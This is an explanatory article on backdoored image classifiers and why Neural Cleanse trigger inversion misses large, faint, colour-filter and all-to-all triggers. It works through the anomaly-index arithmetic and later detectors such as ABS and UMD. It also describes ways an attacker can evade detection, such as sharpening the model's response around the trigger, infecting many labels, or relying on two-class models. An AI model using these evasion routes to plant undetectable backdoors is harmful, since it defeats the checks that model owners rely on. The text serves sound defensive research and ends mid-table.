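# Why mask-and-pattern trigger inversion fails on warping, filter and invisible backdoors

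## How mask-and-pattern inversion looks for a backdoor

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of traffic signs. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has trained into the classifier and that appears only when the input has a particular trigger. The trigger may be a patch in one corner, a colour filter, a slight warp of the whole picture or faint noise. The model performs as its owner expects on clean pictures, but it assigns any picture with the trigger to the target label, a class that the attacker chose beforehand.

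In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces this kind of attack to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to the target label, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with that label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented a method for finding such a backdoor in a trained model. The method, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to recover a trigger from the model without access to the attacker's own trigger.

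IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme in which teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in those competitions. One weakness they name is that it assumes the trigger is consistent and small. Both assumptions come from how *Neural Cleanse* defines and measures a trigger.

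### The defender's position

The defender gets the model from someone else, either an outside firm that trained it or a third party that altered a sound model and posted the copy for download. Many organisations acquire models this way, with little or no view of the training data, and Reese and colleagues say this is why the IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting models after training. The defender therefore cannot search the training set for doctored images. Testing accuracy on clean images does not help either, because a backdoored model gives the expected results on them.

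The defender has the model and all its weights, some correctly labelled clean images, and computing power. Not many images are needed. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the training data with half of the test set. *UNICORN* (2023), a later inversion method, needs ten clean images per class in its default setting. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a recent descendant for models that link images and text, needs about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's own data. None of these methods requires triggered images.

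Wang and colleagues built their test on a property that follows from the purpose of the attack: adding the same trigger to any picture makes the model assign it the target label. They also considered three other approaches. Scanning inputs for a trigger is hard because it can take any shape. Looking for anomalies in the network's internal layers requires an understanding of those layers that researchers did not have. An earlier paper had suggested checking whether a model's mistakes lean towards one label, but this consistently failed on a traffic sign classifier that Wang's team had infected.

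They explain this geometrically. A classifier divides a high-dimensional space into regions, one for each label. In a clean model, a single change that moves the images of every other class into the region for label A has to be large, because those images start in different places and most of them are far from A. A backdoor creates a new direction in the space, and the same short step in that direction, called a shortcut, moves nearly any image into A regardless of its other features.

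A model can also learn shortcuts in ordinary training, by picking up accidental regularities in its data. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Finding a shortcut through inversion therefore doesn't show that an attacker put it there. *Neural Cleanse* bases that further inference on the shortcut's size.

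### The objective

Wang and colleagues write every trigger in one form:

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here x is the clean image and x' the triggered one. The pattern Δ is a second image with the same height, width and colour channels. The mask m assigns each pixel position a value from 0 to 1, which all its colour channels share. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1, leaves it unchanged where m is 0, and blends with it in between. For example, a white square in the corner has a mask that is 1 on the square and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern that is white on the square. The attacks known at the time used only the values 0 and 1, but Wang and colleagues allowed fractions so that they could optimise the mask by gradient descent, which adjusts values in small steps.

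For each candidate label y, the defender then solves

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ|m|

across the clean images. The function f is the classifier, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier confidently assigns x' to y. The term |m| is the mask norm, the sum of all the mask's values (its L1 norm). The weight λ sets the price of a large mask against the price of images that fail to flip.

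The size term is necessary. If m is 1 everywhere and Δ is any picture that the model recognises as y, every input becomes that picture and receives the label y. This solution exists for every label of every working classifier, clean or not, and its norm equals the number of pixels. The existence of a mask and pattern that work is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a result that partly resembles this case. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane.

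Raising λ shrinks the mask but makes the images harder to flip. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the optimisation so that more than 99% of the clean images flip, and they found detection insensitive to the exact threshold. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes the schedule: λ starts small, to secure a high success rate, and then rises gradually to shrink the mask.

The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so they repeat the search for each one. A model with N labels yields N inverted triggers and N norms. This loop takes most of the computing time. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on a single graphics processor. They also offer a faster version, since gradient descent reaches a rough solution within its first few iterations. It runs a few iterations for every label, then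 completes the search only for labels whose masks are already small and for a random sample used to estimate the spread.

### The anomaly index

The typical mask norm depends on the size of the images and on how distinct the classes are, so the test compares the labels of one model with each other instead of using a fixed threshold for the norm. It takes the median of the N norms and each norm's distance from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. The test flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median, since an unusually large mask only means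 that the label is hard to reach.

The code that Wang and colleagues released comes with an infected traffic-sign model, and its output shows the arithmetic. The median norm is 64.47 and the scaled deviation 13.24. Label 33 has a norm of 16.12, about what an opaque patch of 4 × 4 pixels would cost. Its index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

which is well above 2, and label 33 is the only label flagged. The same figures give the cut-off for this model. Two scaled deviations below the median is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38.0, so the test flags any label with a mask norm under 38.

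Wang and colleagues justify the threshold on the grounds that a value above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, but this reasoning considers only one label at a time. If the norms were exactly normally distributed, about one clean label in 44 would fall two deviations below the median. Traffic-sign models of this kind have 43 labels, so false alarms would be common. The actual norms cannot fall below zero and their distribution is skewed, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and all the clean models in their experiments stayed under 2. The threshold is best treated as a rule that worked on those models, without a guaranteed error rate.

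### Five premises

The inference from a backdoor to a flagged label needs five premises, and each can fail separately.

Mask-and-pattern inversion assumes that a mask m and a pattern Δ can express the trigger. It searches only changes that turn an input x into (1 − m)x + mΔ, so triggers of any other form are not among the candidates. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which catalogues inversion methods, treats this formula as one of several ways to describe a backdoor. According to *UNICORN*, earlier methods generally assumed that the trigger was a small static pattern in pixel space and expressed it with a mask and a pattern.

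The search assumes *sharing*, meaning that one trigger works on all images, so it fits a single mask m and a single pattern Δ to the whole set of clean pictures. Wang and colleagues use this property to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are tiny changes computed for one image that do nothing when added to another. Using the same mask for every picture also keeps the trigger in the same place. NIST notes that trigger reconstruction assumes a fixed location and generally a fixed pattern, and expects difficulty with triggers that spread through the image or change with the input. The trigger must also work across classes, so a backdoor that works only on pictures from one source class need not produce a change that the search can find.

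Mask-and-pattern inversion assumes that the trigger is much smaller than any change that would send all images to a clean label. This assumption can fail if the attacker's trigger is large, or if a clean label has a small shortcut of its own. *Pick your Poison* reports an unpoisoned class for which the reconstructed trigger succeeded almost perfectly, and links this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a clean model on many images. Wang and colleagues set such perturbations aside as belonging to a different threat model, in which the victim model is uninfected, but a defender who does not yet know whether a model is infected cannot exclude them so easily.

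Mask-and-pattern inversion relies on gradient descent to find the small mask if there is one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for their scheme. The objective has many local minima, solutions that no small step improves although better ones exist elsewhere. According to *Pick your Poison*, the search can get stuck in them and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find. Reese and colleagues found that in many backdoored models the output changes only slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. An approximately right trigger therefore already works, which gives gradient descent a broad target and helps explain why the search still succeeds so often. Reese and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train the model so that its output no longer changes slowly there, which evades gradient-based inversion while keeping the backdoor effective.

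The outlier test requires most labels to be clean. Wang and colleagues assume they are, because an attacker who embeds many backdoors in one model runs a greater risk of discovery. If most labels had small shortcuts, the median would itself be the norm of an infected label, and infected labels would not stand out. The test can fail even when most labels are clean, since each additional infected label adds another large distance from the median and so tends to widen the deviation against which distances are measured. Inversion may then recover every trigger correctly while the index stays under 2.

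Together the premises lead the test to flag a label, but it may still detect the backdoor if one of them fails. A model trained on a trigger that no mask can express may also respond to some small patch that its attacker never considered, and the search may find that patch.

### The trigger's size as an upper bound

Write s(t) for the smallest mask norm that sends all images to the target label t, s(i) for the same quantity at a clean label i, and |T| for the mask norm of the attacker's trigger. The argument in *Neural Cleanse* is then a chain of two inequalities:

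s(t) ≤ |T| ≪ s(i) for every clean label i

Given form and sharing, the left-hand inequality follows almost by logic alone. The attacker's trigger is itself one of the candidates, so the smallest candidate cannot be larger than it. This is not quite guaranteed in practice, because a candidate must flip over 99% of images, and some of the triggers in the experiments of Wang and colleagues worked on only about 97%. The right-hand inequality is an empirical assumption about attackers and clean models.

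If the trigger is large, with a norm near or above those of the clean labels, the left-hand inequality still holds but no longer guarantees that s(t) is well below those norms. s(t) can still be small, because training may have taught the model to respond to a fragment of the trigger or to a wider range of changes than the attacker intended. In one of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues examined, the attacker's trigger was a square with a mask norm of 3,481, but the search found a mask with a norm of 311, in a different part of the picture, that had the same effect. The smaller mask made the backdoor easier to detect.

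A statement such as "this trigger covers the whole image, so Neural Cleanse cannot find it" is therefore incomplete. A trigger that covers the whole image gives no reason to expect a small s(t), but a particular model may still have learned a small shortcut, and only a measurement on that model can show whether it did.

### What a faint change costs

Wang and colleagues derive the smallness of triggers from stealth: an attacker who wants to avoid detection will keep the change small. A change that is hard to see, however, need not have a small mask norm. The formula gives the conversion. At any pixel the change is

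x' − x = m(Δ − x)

so a shift of δ requires a mask value of |δ| / |Δ − x|. The pattern cannot leave the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A mid-grey pixel has x = 0.5, and no permitted Δ is further from it than 0.5. The mask value is therefore at least 2|δ|.

The median and deviation from the traffic-sign model above can illustrate the consequence, though this is a calculation and not an experiment on that model. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels, so the mask has 1,024 positions. Shifting every pixel of a uniformly mid-grey image by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, requires a mask value of 0.04 at each position. The mask's norm is then 1,024 × 0.04, or about 41. If that were the smallest mask for the target label, the label's anomaly index would be (64.47 − 40.96) / 13.24, or about 1.8, and the test would miss it. With a shift of 0.01, the norm falls to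 about 20, the index rises to about 3.3, and the test flags the label. The test stops flagging the label when the shift exceeds roughly 0.0186.

The test may still detect a faint change over the whole picture, because the norm multiplies area by opacity and can be small for a large area at very low opacity. Yet the 0.02 shift, which a viewer might well overlook, has the same norm as an opaque patch of 41 pixels, while an easily noticed white 4 × 4 square has a norm of only 16.

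The mask value needed for a given change depends on the pixel's original brightness x, so mid-grey is not typical. Darkening a pixel of brightness 0.1 by 0.02 takes a mask value of at least 0.2, five times the value needed at mid-grey, because black is only 0.1 away. Brightening it by 0.02 takes a mask value of little more than 0.02. The dependence on x also affects the premise that the trigger consists of a mask and a pattern, because one mask and one pattern cannot shift all pictures equally. With m = 0.04 and a white pattern, a black pixel rises by 0.04, a mid-grey pixel rises by 0.02, and a white pixel does not change. A mask and a pattern can therefore only approximate an attacker's rule that adds the same faint noise to every picture.

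Whether the white patch or the faint haze counts as smaller depends on the norm. Counting altered pixels gives 16 for the patch and 1,024 for the haze. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a later method, DualTanh, that approximates this count during inversion. *CLIP-Inspector* instead limits the largest change to any single pixel, a measure under which a haze is small however far it spreads and an opaque patch is large. The L1 norm that Neural Cleanse uses puts a faint trigger between these extremes. The trigger's L1 size is also only an upper bound on the size of the smallest shortcut, so a trigger that measures 41 units escapes the test only if gradient descent can't find a smaller shortcut in the model.

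## Patch triggers: where the size test works and where it already fails

A small opaque patch meets every requirement of mask-and-pattern inversion. A mask and a pattern can express it exactly, it is the same on every image, and its mask norm equals the number of pixels it covers. Wang and colleagues began with such patches, and their results are the baseline for judging failures on other triggers.

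### The 2019 experiments

They trained backdoors into four classifiers: one for handwritten digits (MNIST, 10 labels), one for traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 labels) and two for faces (PubFig, 65 labels, and YouTube Face, 1,283 labels). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image, from 4 × 4 pixels on the digits to 24 × 24 on PubFig. All four backdoors worked on more than 97% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.62 percentage points.

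Two more infected models came from the researchers who developed Trojan Attack, an earlier method in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Both models recognise 2,622 faces. Trojan Square uses a square as its trigger, and Trojan Watermark uses a watermark of text and a symbol. Each trigger covers 7% of the image.

All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. In each infected model, the target label's mask norm was well below that of any clean label. The test also worked when Wang and colleagues filled the square with random colours, and when they used triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB.

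The test also flagged clean labels in two of the infected models, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The defender of the YouTube Face model would have had 24 suspects, only one of them correct. The 23 false alarms are 1.8% of the clean labels, close to the 2.3% expected by chance if the norms were normally distributed. But no label in the clean version of the same model exceeded 2, so the infection may have made other labels easier to reach too, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell. The count also depends on how the defender estimates the spread, since the faster version of the method flagged only nine clean labels.

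Wang and colleagues do not consider these false alarms a problem. A flagged clean label is unusually easy to reach, which is worth knowing, and retraining the model to resist the falsely flagged triggers reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Their view is reasonable if the defender wants to repair the model, but less so if the defender wants to know which class the attacker chose.

Later tests on patches gave weaker results. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. Neural Cleanse scored between 75.6% and 79.9% on three datasets for ordinary patch backdoors. The paper describes the underlying score as based on the number of pixels in the inverted trigger, compared between models, whereas the anomaly index compares labels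 within one model. The figures therefore don't directly contradict the 2019 results, but they suggest that six successes out of six overstate how reliable inversion is on patches.

### What the search returns

The inverted trigger can be smaller than the attacker's trigger, but not larger. The table compares the two triggers in the six infected models. The last column shows the overlap between two sets of neurons, the 1% in the second-to-last layer that matter most for each trigger. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

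| Model | Mask norm of attacker's trigger | Mask norm of inverted trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the first four models, the inverted trigger appears in the same corner as the white square and looks roughly like it, with some pixels missing or in other colours. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the model, which may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and to the size penalty, which removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. On PubFig, the inverted trigger's norm was 70% smaller than the square's.

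In the two Trojan Attack models, the inverted trigger looks different from the attacker's, appears elsewhere in the image and relies on mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which changes chosen neurons but unavoidably affects others. As a result, many patterns besides the attacker's activate the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest it can find.

The mismatch between the inverted trigger and the attacker's own trigger matters for repair. In the Trojan Square model, removing the 30% of neurons that responded most to the inverted trigger cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the inverted trigger cut the attacker's success rate to 3.7%. Retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%, so the inverted trigger accounts for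 only part of the reduction.

A label can also have several unrelated triggers. Wang and colleagues trained a GTSRB model to respond to any of nine white squares, each in a different position. One run of the method found and repaired only one of them, but three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%. Reese and colleagues list several triggers for one label among the cases that can be difficult for inversion. Having several triggers hinders complete repair more than detection, because detection needs only one small inverted trigger.

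Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, formally define this weaker goal as *functional recovery*. For a target label t and a candidate change z, let g(z) be the probability that the model assigns t to an image from another class after the change. Recovery succeeds if it returns any z with g(z) ≥ τ for a chosen threshold τ, whether or not z resembles the attacker's trigger. In these terms, Neural Cleanse sets τ at about 0.99, considers only changes that a mask and a pattern can express, and looks for the one with the smallest norm.

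More recent evidence suggests that backdoors commonly respond to changes the attacker never used. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger shifts a model's internal representation of an image, then computed other changes to the image that cause a similar shift. These alternatives still worked on more than 90% of images, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. However, they computed each change for a single image. Such changes can also fool clean models, so they checked the direction of the internal shift. Their results support the view that many different changes can activate the same backdoor, but do not show that any of them is a small patch that works on every image.

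### How large a patch can grow

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the image, and the inverted trigger grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the target label's norm could no longer be told apart from those of the clean labels, and the index fell below 2. The largest patch they could detect covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face.

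They attribute these limits to the mask sizes of clean labels. A fairly large trigger still stands out if sending every image to a clean label takes a much larger mask. They expect the mask norms of clean labels to rise with the number of labels. The three datasets fit this expectation only loosely, since GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST but almost the same limit.

Even so, the test can catch larger triggers than its threshold would suggest. In the released traffic-sign model, it flags norms below about 38, while a 14 × 14 square has a norm of 196, three times that model's median. If the models in the size experiment had similar clean norms, the test could flag the label with a 14 × 14 trigger only because the search found a mask less than a fifth as large. Had the test measured the attacker's own square, it would have missed even a 7 × 7 trigger, which has a norm of 49.

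When the patch is large, the inverted trigger may also look unlike the real one. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) shows an example in which Neural Cleanse returned several incorrect patterns for a large trigger. Wang and colleagues note that people notice large patches more easily, but leave open whether an attacker could enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious.

### Many infected labels

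Wang and colleagues also put several backdoors into one model, each with its own trigger and target label. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once they infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. They could detect at most 3 infected labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On GTSRB, inversion still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and these triggers all had smaller norms than those recovered for clean labels.

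The released traffic-sign model can illustrate how infected labels lower the index by pulling the median down and widening the spread. If the clean norms follow a normal distribution with that model's median of 64.47 and scaled deviation of 13.24, and every infected label has a norm of 16.12, then a single infected label out of 43 has an index of about 3.5. With eight infected labels, the median falls to about 61, the scaled deviation rises to about 18, and the index drops to 2.5. With thirteen, the median is about 57, the scaled deviation is about 25, and the index is 1.7, so the test flags nothing. In this calculation, the index falls below 2 at about twelve infected labels, somewhat more than in the actual models.

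Infecting many labels makes the attack less effective on some models. On YouTube Face, the average success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels had a trigger. But the MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every label with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

A classifier with only two labels can never fail the test, whatever its norms. Call them a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so both norms lie (b − a)/2 from it, and the median of those two distances is also (b − a)/2. The index is therefore

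((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

for both labels. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out, Neural Cleanse will therefore consider any two-class model clean.

Later detectors changed the comparison. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) tests each class separately against a fixed threshold. *UMD* (2023) first selects the most suspicious combinations of classes, then excludes them when estimating the normal spread so that a backdoor cannot distort that estimate.

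### Backdoors without a single target label

In an all-to-all backdoor, one trigger shifts every class to the next, so a digit classifier labels a 0 as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and a 9 as a 0. Most defences of the time did not cover this case. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* reports that all but one of the defences it examined assumed that triggered images go to a single label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that trigger reconstruction assumes a trigger that works on images from any source class.

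Suppose the trigger is a 4 × 4 white square, which Neural Cleanse easily detects when there is one target label. For label 5, the search needs a mask that sends 99% of the images from the other nine classes to 5. The square sends only the 4s there, about one image in nine, so it is not an acceptable solution for label 5. The same is true of every other label. The inequality s(t) ≤ |T| therefore no longer follows, and unless the model has learned some other shortcut, the masks will be about as large as in a clean model. Even if the backdoor did make the masks smaller, it would probably do so for all ten labels, and none would stand out.

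Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, trained backdoors into CIFAR-10 models with a 3 × 3 white square and then applied six defences, including Neural Cleanse. With one target class, the defences cut the trigger's success rate from 97.4% to less than 12.1%. With several target classes, including the case where the trigger shifts each class to the next, the same defences worked in only a limited number of cases. These figures measure how well the defences removed the backdoor rather than whether the outlier test flagged a label, so they support the argument only indirectly. The argument also implies that two target classes are enough to defeat the search for a single target, because if the trigger splits the images between two labels, no label receives all of them. This would hold even though the 2019 experiments could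 detect three infected labels out of ten on MNIST.

A defender can instead search each pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues proposed this for backdoors that work only on certain source classes, and it succeeded on an MNIST model with one infected pair. They did not try it on an all-to-all backdoor, but it might work there too. With ten classes, the backdoor would infect only ten of the 90 ordered pairs, so the infected pairs would still be a small minority in the outlier test.

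Searching every pair of classes is slow. The YouTube Face model has about 1.6 million pairs, and at 14.6 seconds per search, the time measured in the original experiment, one processor would need about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme to reduce the number of searches but left its evaluation to future work. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) also searches pair by pair, looking for a faint pattern that, when added to images of one class, makes the model classify most of them as another. *UMD* extends pairwise detection to backdoors with arbitrary combinations of source and target classes.

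### When gradient descent misses the mask

Even when a small mask exists, the search may not find it. Part of the difficulty comes from the formula, in which the mask multiplies the pattern. Written as

x' = x + m(Δ − x)

it shows how the two interfere. Let g be the rate at which the classification loss changes with a pixel of the triggered image. The loss then changes at the rate m·g with the pattern and g·(Δ − x) with the mask. Where m is close to 0, the pattern hardly moves, however much a better colour would help. Where Δ is close to x, the classification loss gives the mask little reason to grow, while the size penalty keeps shrinking it. A pixel that starts with an unhelpful colour can therefore drop out of the mask before the search has found the colour that would have worked.

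In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) conclude that Neural Cleanse gets stuck because it multiplies the mask by the pattern. They plotted its loss around the best solution along two random directions and found several separate dips. Their own method adjusts the pixels directly, without a mask, and its loss slopes down along a single valley to the best solution.

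They compared the methods on a clean CIFAR-10 model by searching for a change that makes it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of images, while their method altered 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. But the gap in size depends on the measure. Many of the mask values that Neural Cleanse found were below 0.1, and if the 725 values averaged 0.05, the mask norm would be about 36, roughly the same as for 39 opaque pixels. So Neural Cleanse may have done reasonably well here by its own norm, even though it altered far more pixels. Its lower success rate is clearer evidence that it searched poorly.

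Tao and colleagues show two examples from infected IARPA competition models in which the inverted trigger shrank from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351. When they replaced the optimiser in K-arm, a leading detector derived from Neural Cleanse, its accuracy on 300 models rose by only 2%, from already close to 90%. For patches, detectors often seem able to overcome the rough loss surface.

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why they can, based on the *trigger effective radius*. For a triggered image, this is the smallest change to the pixels under the trigger that makes the model give a different label. The model's radius is the average over many images. A large radius means an imperfect trigger, such as a patch with somewhat wrong colours, still activates the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues found that backdoors often tolerated more noise in the trigger than the model's ordinary task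 tolerated in the features it relies on.

Gradient descent finds a trigger more easily when near misses also work. A search that starts from a random mask and pattern is more likely to begin within reach of a working trigger, and it can take larger steps without jumping over the solution. With a small radius, the defender needs more starting points and smaller steps, and small steps make the search slower and more likely to settle in the wrong local minimum. Zhu and colleagues prove versions of this for simplified functions. For a piecewise linear function of one variable, for example, the chance of reaching the best solution increases with the width of the region around it. Real classifiers are much more complicated, so the proofs support the explanation but don't guarantee it.

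They also measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, with ten clean and ten backdoored models for each. The larger the radius, the better Neural Cleanse detected the attack, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in its AUC (r² = 0.60). Ten attacks is a small sample. Some also used warps or other triggers that a mask and pattern represent poorly, so part of the correlation may reflect the form of the trigger rather than the difficulty of the search.

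Training can shrink this radius while the trigger keeps working. When Zhu and colleagues did this to patch backdoors, Neural Cleanse's AUC fell to about 55%. Two earlier attacks, WaNet and the input-aware attack, also restrict what activates the backdoor by training on wrong-trigger images, which carry a different trigger and keep their correct label.

### How far the backdoor departs from the ordinary task

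The final report of the IARPA programme considers detectability independently of any particular search. Reese and colleagues compare the probability distributions over images and labels for the model's ordinary task and for the task the backdoored model has learned. The further apart these distributions are, the easier the backdoor should be to detect. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) had already measured detectability by the similarity of the two tasks.

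The distance d depends on four quantities:

- Pr(B) is the probability that an ordinary image is one on which the trigger works.
- β is the probability of triggered images in the backdoor task, divided by Pr(B).
- κ is Pr(B) divided by the probability that such triggered images occur in the ordinary task.
- D measures how differently the two tasks label triggered images.

If κβ is at least 1, which Reese and colleagues consider generally true, then

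(β/Z − (1 − D)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A white square in exactly the right corner hardly ever occurs in ordinary pictures, so κ is very large and the two bounds nearly meet. The distance is then close to (β/Z) · Pr(B), and it grows with the share of images on which the trigger works.

This is related to the effective radius. Reese and colleagues note that a trigger that tolerates small variations activates the backdoor on more inputs, which raises Pr(B). This tolerance therefore makes a backdoor more distinct from the ordinary task, as well as easier for gradient descent to find. They also note that β rises when the backdoored model disagrees with a clean one on images without the trigger. Wang and colleagues attributed the small inverted trigger in Trojan Square to this kind of side effect.

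A test can miss a backdoor even if the backdoor is far from the ordinary task. An all-to-all backdoor works on images of every class, so its Pr(B) is at least as high as that of a single-target backdoor with the same white square. If β is also the same, the two are about equally far from the ordinary task, but the Neural Cleanse search suits only the single-target one.

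## Colour-filter triggers

An Instagram-style photo filter recolours a whole picture by applying one rule to every pixel. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained backdoors that respond to two of these filters. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast to imitate photographs from the 1980s. The Gotham filter makes it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tint. On CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs, the filters made the models assign the target label to at least 98.7% of images on average, and the backdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 4.6 percentage points.

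The attacker applies the same filter to every image, so the filter is a shared trigger. But the change at each position depends on the colour already there, so it differs from image to image. Neural Cleanse can express the filter only if a single mask and pattern reproduce its effect on all images.

### Three filters and the formula

The simplest filter is a colour wash, which blends every pixel with the same colour c:

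x' = 0.7x + 0.3c

The formula (1 − m)x + mΔ expresses a wash of colour c at 30% opacity exactly, with a mask value of 0.3 everywhere and a pattern filled with c. But the mask is far too large for the size test to flag. On a 32 × 32 image its norm is 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, nearly five times the median of 64.47 in the released traffic-sign model. That model's cut-off is about 38, so the wash's own mask would count as small only at an opacity below 3.7%.

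A contrast boost pushes each value away from mid-grey:

x' = 0.5 + 1.3(x − 0.5)

To match the 1.3-times contrast boost, the formula would need a mid-grey pattern and a mask value of −0.3, but the search allows only values from 0 to 1. A mask value m in that range can only move a pixel towards the pattern, so two images that differ by d at some position differ by (1 − m)d after the change, which is never more than d. The contrast boost increases the difference to 1.3d, as long as neither pixel reaches black or white. A permitted mask can't approximate the boost well either. At a position where the images have an average brightness of 0.5, the mask value with the smallest mean squared error is 0, which leaves the images unchanged.

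Sepia mixes the colour channels. A common recipe computes the new red value as 0.393 of the old red, plus 0.769 of the green and 0.189 of the blue. Suppose two photographs have a red value of 0.4 and a blue value of 0.2 at the same pixel, but the green value is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. Sepia gives them new red values of about 0.35 and 0.66. The mask formula computes the new red from the old red alone, as (1 − m) × 0.4 + mΔ, so it gives both pixels the same value, and no choice of m and Δ can match sepia in both. This is a problem only because the search uses the same mask and pattern for many images. For a single photograph, an opaque mask with the filtered photograph as its pattern reproduces any filter.

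The wash therefore violates only the assumption about the trigger's size, while the contrast boost and sepia violate the assumption about its form. Nashville and Gotham both raise contrast, and Gotham also mixes channels, because a grey pixel's brightness depends on all three colours. Neither filter can be written exactly as a mask and pattern, so no |T| limits s(t), and Neural Cleanse can detect the backdoor only if the model has also learned a small shortcut that a mask can express.

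### Searching for a filter instead of a mask

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), proposed by Liu and colleagues, assumes that training on a trigger leaves at least one neuron that can produce the target label almost by itself. To find this neuron, ABS runs a clean image through the network and varies the activation of one neuron in a layer while holding the others fixed. In Liu and colleagues' example, the neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the target label's score jumps only when the activation comes near 70.

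Ordinary neurons can raise a label's score too, but they tend to do so for only some images or for several labels at once. For each neuron, ABS therefore takes the smallest rise in each label's score across all the images, then ranks neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these values. This step needs only one clean image per label, and ABS treats the ten highest-ranked neurons as suspects.

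A neuron may respond to artificial stimulation in a way that no real picture could cause, so ABS checks each suspect neuron by searching for a change to the image that activates it strongly while hardly affecting the rest of its layer. For patches, the change is a mask and a pattern. For filters, each new pixel is a weighted sum of four values: the old pixel, and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels in a small window around it. The search optimises the weights without confining them to the range from 0 to 1, so it can give the old pixel a weight of 1.3 and the local average a weight of −0.3. That combination raises local contrast, which a mask cannot do.

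The filter search also measures trigger size differently. It rewards structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look, so it can change every pixel if the objects stay recognisable. The weight of this term matters in much the same way as λ in Neural Cleanse. On one network architecture, inverted triggers worked on 98% of images at the default weight but on only 25% when Liu and colleagues increased the weight tenfold.

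The ABS paper reports tests on 144 clean models and 177 backdoored ones, 44 of which had filter triggers. The table shows the results for the two datasets with small images. The ABS column gives the share of held-out clean images that the inverted filter sent to the target label, averaged over three models for each filter. The other columns give the share of models in which Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label when it had the full training set.

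| Dataset and network | ABS: success of inverted filter (Nashville / Gotham) | Neural Cleanse: filter models detected | Neural Cleanse: patch and noise models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
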